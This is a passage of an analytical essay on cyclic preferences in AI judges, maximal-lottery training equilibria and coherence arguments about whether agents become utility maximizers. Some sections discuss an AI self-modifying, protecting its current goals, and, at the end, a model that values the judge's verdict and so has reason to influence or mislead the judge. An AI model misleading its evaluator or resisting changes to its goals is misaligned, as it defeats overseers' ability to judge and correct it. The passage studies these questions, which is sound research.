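Cycles among clearly different options are easier to find when a few conflicting criteria each get a vote. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) treats measures such as accuracy, running time and output length as voters choosing between language models. It tests every combination of three measures from a list of six. In 51 of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, at least one combination produced a cycle. Because a single cycle was enough to count a subject, this result doesn't show that a typical comparison is cyclic.

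An AI judge could produce similar cycles if it emphasized different qualities in different comparisons. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) constructs training data this way. Each prompt has three responses, and a different quality, such as honesty or helpfulness, decides each comparison between them. Some prompts also have a fourth response that is better than the other three on every quality considered.

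Judges trained on the prompts with four responses first rose from 50% to 75% accuracy as they learned that the fourth response always won, then toward 100% as they learned the cycle among the other three. A judge with too few internal dimensions failed to learn the cycle. So a judge may miss even strong cycles in its data if its training is short or its design is too simple. Because the cycles were artificial, the experiment doesn't measure how common cycles are in ordinary data.

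### Why near-ties still matter

People may not care which of two nearly equal responses they get, but a policy trained with a weak enough penalty can still depend heavily on the difference. If we divide every margin in the running example by 20, A beats B 51.5% of the time, B beats C 51%, and C beats A 50.5%. The maximal lottery depends only on the ratios between the margins, so its probabilities are still 1/3 for A, 1/6 for B and 1/2 for C.

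With a penalty, the equilibrium depends on the size of the margins relative to the penalty strength τ. A penalty of 0.0005 therefore has the same effect here as a penalty of 0.01 in the original example. Munos and colleagues used a penalty of 0.008 for their Nash-MD policies. At that strength, with a uniform reference policy, the equilibrium policy answers A about 43% of the time, B 23% and C 34%. This is still far from an even split, even though every win rate in the cycle is within 1.5 percentage points of a tie.

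Optimization may also make near-ties more common, because as training removes poor responses, the policy increasingly chooses among good ones that differ little in quality. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) cites a study in which AI judges' preferences were more often non-transitive when the items were close in quality. Cycles may therefore be more common among the responses of a highly optimized policy than among ordinary samples.

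Whether a measured cycle can be dismissed as noise depends on the kind of noise. Random errors in individual comparisons tend to average out over a long training run, but a fixed judge makes the same error about a particular pair every time, so its errors still shift the equilibrium. Position bias is easier to remove, since a developer can average the judge's answers over both orderings of each pair.

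However, a cycle of near-ties has little effect on win rates. In the example with smaller margins, a policy that always answers A still wins 49.5% of the time in its worst matchup. Training may not be precise enough to act on such small differences, since it takes about 38,000 comparisons to distinguish 50.5% from 50% with 95% confidence. A real training run may therefore settle on one response even when the mathematical optimum is a mixture.

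### Training data that rule out cycles

Some practical versions of game-theoretic training remove cycles before the policy learns from the preferences. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (Tsai, Nanda and colleagues, 2026) studies Direct Nash Optimization, which Rosset and colleagues proposed in 2024. In theory, the method uses the same changing reward as SPO, but in the practical version a language model gives each response a single score, and training uses only pairs whose scores differ by a large enough margin.

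When each response gets a single score, the preferences among responses to one prompt can't form a cycle. The margin requirement also removes near-ties, where a pairwise judge would be most likely to produce a cycle. Tsai and colleagues generated and scored new responses to each prompt in only one round of training, so later scores couldn't introduce a cycle.

This method raised the win rate of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct against GPT-4o from 31.7% to 45.3% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark that compares models' answers to instructions and adjusts for length. Since the training preferences for each prompt were transitive, the improvement can't be due to learning from cycles. A developer can therefore use a method derived from the preference game and still train the model on an ordinary ranking for each prompt.

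## Do training and reflection push such an agent toward a single utility function?

Training and reflection do not generally push such an agent toward a single utility function. When a judge's preferences are cyclic, training toward the maximal lottery does not push the policy to break the cycle. An agent that reflects on its preferences can stop making trades that lead in a circle at a loss without adopting a single utility function, and no successor beats the maximal lottery under the agent's own pairwise preferences. But many successors tie with it, including agents that always give the same response, so a tiny side benefit or an arbitrary choice could still turn the agent into a scalar maximizer. Training might also produce a model whose single goal is the judge's approval, though that goal doesn't give each response a fixed value.

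### The arguments from reflection and selection

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro gave an early version of both arguments. *The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argues that self-improving systems of any design will tend to clarify their goals and represent them as utility functions, unless something counteracts this. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), a talk about the paper, gives the example of someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. This person will drive in circles, using up time and energy without becoming better off by their own values.

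Other agents can profit from such preferences, so Omohundro expects markets and natural selection to push agents toward rational behavior. These pressures affect only weaknesses that competitors are already exploiting. A self-improving AI could go further by examining its own structure for every possible weakness and removing those that don't take too many resources to fix. Omohundro concludes that, in the limit, it would behave like an expected-utility maximizer.

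Eliezer Yudkowsky makes a similar case in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), using a money pump over pizza toppings. An agent that pays a penny to end up with its original slice has followed a dominated strategy, because keeping the slice would have been strictly better.

Yudkowsky acknowledges that this doesn't determine which preferences the agent should have. Three toppings have six strict rankings, and any of them would prevent the loss. He also qualifies his conclusion about AI, since perfect coherence often takes too much computation. But he argues that if we can't see an advanced AI going in circles, expected utility is the obvious default for describing it.

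Grace describes three ways such arguments could affect real systems. An agent might reform itself, its developers or the training process might favor coherence, or coherent agents might outcompete the rest. Each would matter even if it only made incoherent behavior less likely. Grace also notes that we don't know how strong these forces are, and that humans are still incoherent after hundreds of thousands of years.

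Grace expects reform to leave an agent's preferences close to what they were. For example, an agent that is indifferent to trading a red ball for anything from ten to fifteen blue ones will probably settle on about twelve. A preference cycle has no such middle value, so the agent has to reverse or drop at least one preference. In the running example, the weakest preference is C over A, and reversing it gives the ranking A, B, C.

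### What the coherence theorems establish

Elliott Thornley argues in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that the theorems people cite don't prove that agents who avoid dominated strategies must maximize expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem starts from conditions on preferences and doesn't mention exploitation. The complete class theorem does connect undominated policies with expected utility, but only for agents whose preferences are already complete and transitive. Yudkowsky calls the complete class theorem the real argument for expected utility, and describes the demonstrations in his own essay as intuitive arguments that a theorem ought to exist.

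Thornley focuses on completeness, the condition that an agent can compare any two options. Someone might have no preference between a Fabergé egg and a lost wedding album, and still have none after we add a dollar to the egg. Thornley calls this a preferential gap rather than indifference, because an indifferent person would choose the egg once we added the dollar. An agent with gaps could trade the egg for the album and then the album for the egg minus a dollar, but its preferences don't require it to make both trades.

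The agent can avoid the loss by never choosing an option that is worse than one it has already turned down. Thornley shows that this rule never requires the agent to act against a preference, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows the coming offers, and it reasons backward from the last one. A capable agent could therefore be safe from money pumps of this kind without a utility function.

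The rule doesn't protect an agent with the judge's preferences, because they aren't transitive. The agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Suppose it holds A and swaps it for C. An exploiter then offers B. The rule forbids accepting, because B is worse than the rejected A, so the agent keeps C although it prefers B. If the exploiter now offers A for a small fee, the rule forbids both refusing and accepting. Refusing leaves the agent with C, which is worse than the rejected B, and accepting gives it A with a fee, which is worse than the rejected A.

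In a comment on Thornley's post, Shah proved a short theorem that applies directly to cycles. Let m(x, y) be the amount an agent would pay to move from situation x to situation y, and assume that no series of moves ending where it began has a positive total payment. Then:

if m(x, y) > 0 and m(y, z) > 0, then m(z, x) < 0.

If m(z, x) were zero or more, the round trip from x to y to z and back to x would have a positive total, contrary to the assumption. Thornley accepts the theorem but points out that it rules out only cycles. It doesn't establish completeness or the other conditions for expected utility.

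So Thornley's criticism defends agents with gaps in their preferences, but not agents with cyclic preferences. The assumptions Shah lists provide a better defense of those. The theorem assumes that the agent has a price for every move, that its prices don't change over time, and that avoiding a money pump matters even if nobody is there to run one. A resolute agent's prices depend on its earlier plan, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. The theorem also doesn't show that a model loses anything if it only answers prompts and never trades. Such a model could pick A over B, B over C, and C over A for years without visibly wasting anything, and an observer who assumed it had a utility function over responses would be wrong.

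Shah had objected that any behavior fits some utility function. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* replies that we should ask when it is a good idea to model an agent as a utility maximizer. When it is, the agent's behavior will seem goal-directed, at least to whoever is using the model. By this standard, a scalar is a poor model of the maximal lottery in the running example, because the judge's pairwise margins predict how often the policy gives each response and the frozen scores don't.

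### What training toward the equilibrium rewards

If training always selected for a scalar goal, it should favor moving the maximal lottery toward a single best response. The equilibrium objective does the opposite. Take a policy that plays the lottery and shift a fraction ε of its probability toward one response, reducing the others in proportion. Its worst-case win probability changes from 0.5 to

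- 0.5 − 0.1ε if it moves toward "always A", which loses to C
- 0.5 − 0.2ε if it moves toward "always C", which loses to B
- 0.5 − 0.3ε if it moves toward "always B", which loses to A.

Every such move lowers the objective. A self-play run may still stop near a single response, but if it does, it has failed to reach the optimum.

Training on pairs gives a clearer counterexample, because the optimal choices form a cycle. If the developer trains one model on the menus {A, B}, {B, C} and {A, C}, a policy that always picks the judge's favorite has a worst-case win probability of 50% on every menu. A policy that follows the ranking A, B, C must pick A from {A, C}, and A beats C only 40% of the time. This lowers its average worst-case win probability over the three menus to 46.7%. The ranking C, A, B averages 43.3%, and B, C, A averages 40%. The other three rankings each go against two of the judge's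 preferences, and none averages more than 40%.

Training with a reward model that has separate scores for each prompt would produce the same cycle, so the cycle isn't specific to the game. The example shows that training doesn't always select for one fixed score per response, but it isn't evidence about typical models, since clear cycles among the best responses seem to be uncommon.

The argument from selection is stronger for long tasks. If a developer grades an agent on what it has achieved by the end of a task, an agent that keeps undoing its own work gets a lower grade, which creates pressure to remove the circling. But when a judge compares whole trajectories, the maximal lottery can exclude wasteful trajectories and still mix A, B and C, so training can select against waste without selecting against the cycle itself. If the grade is one number, such as the share of software tests passed,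 training does aim at a scalar. But the developer chose that scalar, so it doesn't show that training creates scalar goals from cyclic preferences.

#### Learning to seek approval

A defender of the argument from selection can reply that a capable model may learn a simpler goal. A model that answers millions of prompts can't memorize a separate lottery for each one. It needs a general way to produce responses that do well, such as predicting the judge and aiming for its approval. A model with the scalar goal of winning the comparison can still make cyclic choices among responses, so observing a cycle wouldn't refute this hypothesis.

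However, the goal of winning does not determine the lottery's proportions, so training would have to instill them separately, perhaps as a habit or as a rule of preparing for the worst-case opponent.

It is also unclear whether training produces goals of this kind. *Contra "Strong Coherence"* argues that decision-making in intelligent systems is best described as carrying out computations that correlated with better performance in the past, rather than as maximizing expected utility for fixed final goals. On this view, a model might learn which features usually win without having any goal that involves the judge.

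One possible test is to tell the model that a new judge with the opposite preferences will compare its answers. A model that seeks approval should change its answers, while a model acting on learned habits should mostly keep them. The test isn't decisive, because an obedient model might take this as an instruction to write differently.

### How coherent are language models' preferences?

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin et al., 2025) provides the most direct support for a link between capability and coherence. The researchers wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property, and asked 18 open and 5 proprietary language models which of two states they would prefer. Each model had to answer with a single letter. The researchers repeated the questions with the options in both orders and combined the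 answers into a probability of preferring one state to the other.

Mazeika and colleagues then tested whether a utility function could explain the answers. In their model, each outcome x has a utility drawn from a normal distribution with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x), and the draws for different outcomes are independent. The probability of preferring x to y is

P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

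where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This probability is above one half only if μ(x) is greater than μ(y), so the fitted preferences can never form a cycle. A good fit is therefore evidence that a single ranking underlies the answers.

Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models had more decisive preferences and that a utility function represented those preferences better. They also sampled sets of three outcomes and calculated the probability that a model's preferences among them formed a cycle. This probability fell sharply with scale, to below 1% for the largest models, and was lower for models that scored higher on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge. They conclude that coherent value systems emerge as models grow.

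For comparison, random answers would give a rate of 25%. If we draw each of the three comparisons in the running example once, using the judge's probabilities, they form a cycle

0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 36%

of the time. A rate below 1% is therefore strong evidence against widespread cycles of this kind. It leaves room for local ones, since 500 outcomes form about 20.7 million sets of three, and 1% of these is about 207,000. Randomly chosen outcomes also tend to differ a lot, while cycles seem to be more common among close alternatives.

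The decline in cycles could occur even if every model had a consistent ranking and the smaller ones followed it less reliably. A model that picks its preferred option 70% of the time in each comparison produces a cycle in 21% of sets of three options, compared with 4.8% at 95% reliability and 1.0% at 99%. The decline therefore doesn't show that larger models repaired cyclic preferences.

Evidence from 2026 is mixed. Buchanan and Foster found nearly transitive investment rankings, which support the idea of stable scalar preferences. The judges in *LFQA-HP-1M* were also capable models, but they produced cycles, which count against it. The tasks differ too much to settle which finding is more typical, because choosing between investments is easier to do consistently than judging long answers.

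None of these comparisons isolates the effect of training on a game-theoretic objective. Mazeika and colleagues compare models by scale and capability, so even if one of their 23 models had been trained on a preference game, the study wouldn't show the effect of that training. They describe RLHF and DPO as the techniques that developers use to steer models, and both assume a score for each response. Researchers who trained models on preference games measured win rates or mixtures of responses, not how consistently a finished model ranks many outcomes.

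Mazeika and colleagues also warn against equating a reward model with the language model's own values. The same caution applies to a judge with cyclic preferences, because a policy could learn to satisfy it on writing tasks and still rank states of the world in a consistent order.

### Would the agent choose a different successor?

The argument from reflection concerns what an agent would want to become. Omohundro argues that a self-improving system should remove its irrationalities, but also that it should protect its current goals, because a successor with different goals might work against them. These two claims conflict when preferences are cyclic, because removing a cycle means giving up a current preference. Grace similarly doubts that an incoherent agent must, by its own standards, want to reform, although Grace's argument assumes that it does.

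We can test this by letting the agent compare possible successors using its current pairwise preferences. It strictly prefers successor q to its current policy p if P(q ≻ p) is greater than one half. If p is the maximal lottery, no successor meets this condition, so the agent does not strictly prefer to become any expected-utility maximizer.

It has no strict reason to refuse either. "Always A", "always B" and "always C" all tie with the lottery, as does any mixture of them. Suppose the agent settles the tie by adopting "always C". What follows depends on how much of itself it has changed:

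- If it changed only its responses and kept its pairwise preferences, it will now prefer "always B", which beats "always C" 70% of the time, and will continue around the cycle from there.
- If it also adopted a utility function that ranks C first, it will judge later successors by that function and stay where it is. It has become a scalar maximizer, but its goal is arbitrary, because a successor that ranked A or B first would have tied with the lottery too.

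Even a slight willingness to accept ties matters in the long run if the agent keeps its pairwise preferences. Imagine that it reviews itself repeatedly and chooses among four policies: the lottery and the three that always give one response. At each review, it considers one of the other three policies at random. It adopts any policy it prefers, and it adopts a policy that ties with probability t. The agent therefore leaves the lottery with probability t per review, and returns from any of the other policies with probability t/3. If it spends a share L of its time at the lottery, these flows balance when

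L · t = (1 − L) · t/3, so L = 1/4.

The value of t cancels out, so an agent that accepts one tie in a thousand eventually spends three quarters of its time on the other policies, as does one that always accepts ties, though the first takes longer to leave the lottery. Only an agent that never accepts a tie stays at the lottery for good. A different list of candidates would change the exact share but wouldn't remove the weakness, because from each single-response policy some other policy always looks better.

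Small benefits or drawbacks of switching can also determine whether the agent keeps the lottery. Omohundro expects a system to deliberate carefully before modifying itself, since a mistake could affect its whole future. If making the change lowers a successor's win probability by two percentage points, "always C" wins only 48% of the time against the lottery, and the agent stays as it is. But if always giving one response saves computation worth two points, "always C" wins 52% of the time and the agent has a strict reason to switch. So the lottery's stability under reflection depends on considerations unrelated to the cycle.

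#### Stability with a penalty

The regularized equilibrium π* is more stable, at least on paper. With a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, it is the only best response to itself. By the earlier derivation, a successor π falls short of π* by

τ · KL(π, π*).

The loss is zero only if the successor is the same policy. For "always C", it is τ · ln(1/π*(C)). With a uniform reference, that is about 0.10 at a penalty strength of 0.1 and about 0.007 at 0.01. The equilibrium remains a strict optimum at any positive penalty, but its advantage over "always C" becomes very small as the penalty shrinks.

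The result also requires the agent to count the penalty when it reflects. The developer adds the penalty to the training objective, but the model need not come to value closeness to the reference policy. An agent that reflects using only the judge's preferences would find some alternatives better than the penalized policy. At τ = 0.1, "always A" beats it 52.2% of the time. The agent would then have a strict reason to switch, and if it kept its pairwise preferences it would next prefer "always C", and so on around the cycle. For such an agent, the penalty makes matters worse, because the agent strictly prefers some alternatives that would have tied with the trained policy if there had been no penalty.

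#### When the agent expects trades

An agent that expects to face exploiters has a better reason to change. In the Upfront Money Pump, an agent that reasons backward from its preferences pays a fee to keep A and ends up with A⁻. The table shows what each of four possible successors would end up with if it faced the same offers, using the earlier fee of two percentage points.

| Successor | Result | Win probability against the unreformed agent | Win probability in worst matchup with another successor |
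|---|---|---|---|
| Utility function that ranks A first | A | 52% | 40% |
| Utility function that ranks B first | B | 22% | 20% |
| Utility function that ranks C first | C | 62% | 30% |
| Resolute plan that follows the maximal lottery | A, B or C in the lottery's proportions | 52% | 50% |

Reflection favors reform here, since three of the four successors beat the unreformed agent, but it doesn't favor every way of becoming coherent. By the agent's present preferences, a successor that ranks B first is much worse than one that loses a small fee, because the judge prefers A to B far more strongly than it dislikes the fee.

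Reflection does not require a utility function either. The successor that ranks C first has the best record against the unreformed agent, but it loses 70% of the time to the successor that ranks B first. The resolute successor pays no fee and never loses more than half the time to any other successor. So in this example, the argument from reflection supports avoiding waste, but adopting a single utility function over A, B and C needs some other reason.

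### When each response makes sense

An agent with cyclic preferences can break the cycle, keep its preferences and act resolutely, or treat winning as its real goal. The best option depends on its situation.

**Breaking the cycle** is the simplest protection for an agent that trades often, can't commit to a plan, or doesn't remember what it turned down earlier. It also does little harm when the preferences in the cycle are near-ties, because an agent that always gives the same response then loses little even in its worst matchup.

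Even this response needn't lead to a single utility function. The agent could keep its strongest preference, A over B, and treat the other two pairs as preferential gaps. Its strict preferences would then be transitive, so Thornley's rule would protect it from this kind of exploitation without ever making it act against a preference. Starting with A, it could swap A for C, refuse B, and then keep C if someone offered it A for a fee. But no utility function would represent its preferences, because they would be incomplete.

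**Resolute choice** makes more sense when the agent can foresee the relevant offers and commit to a plan, or when its developer trained it on whole series of trades. It lets the agent act on all three pairwise preferences, and it is the only successor in the table that no other successor beats. But the agent must sometimes refuse an option it currently prefers, which Gustafsson regards as irrational. It must also recognize when a new offer belongs to a series its plan already covers.

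**Adopting winning as the goal** fits an agent whose results depend on a contest, like the brokers competing for a fund manager's reward. Training that bases reward on little besides the judge's verdict could also lead a model to this goal, especially if the model can predict the judge well. The agent doesn't have to change any preferences, because its cyclic choices already follow from trying to beat different rivals.

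The new goal could still change the agent's policy, because the agent would keep the maximal lottery only if it also prepared for its worst possible opponent. This is the least attractive of the three responses for a developer, because an agent that values the verdict itself, rather than the responses being judged, has a reason to influence or mislead the judge.
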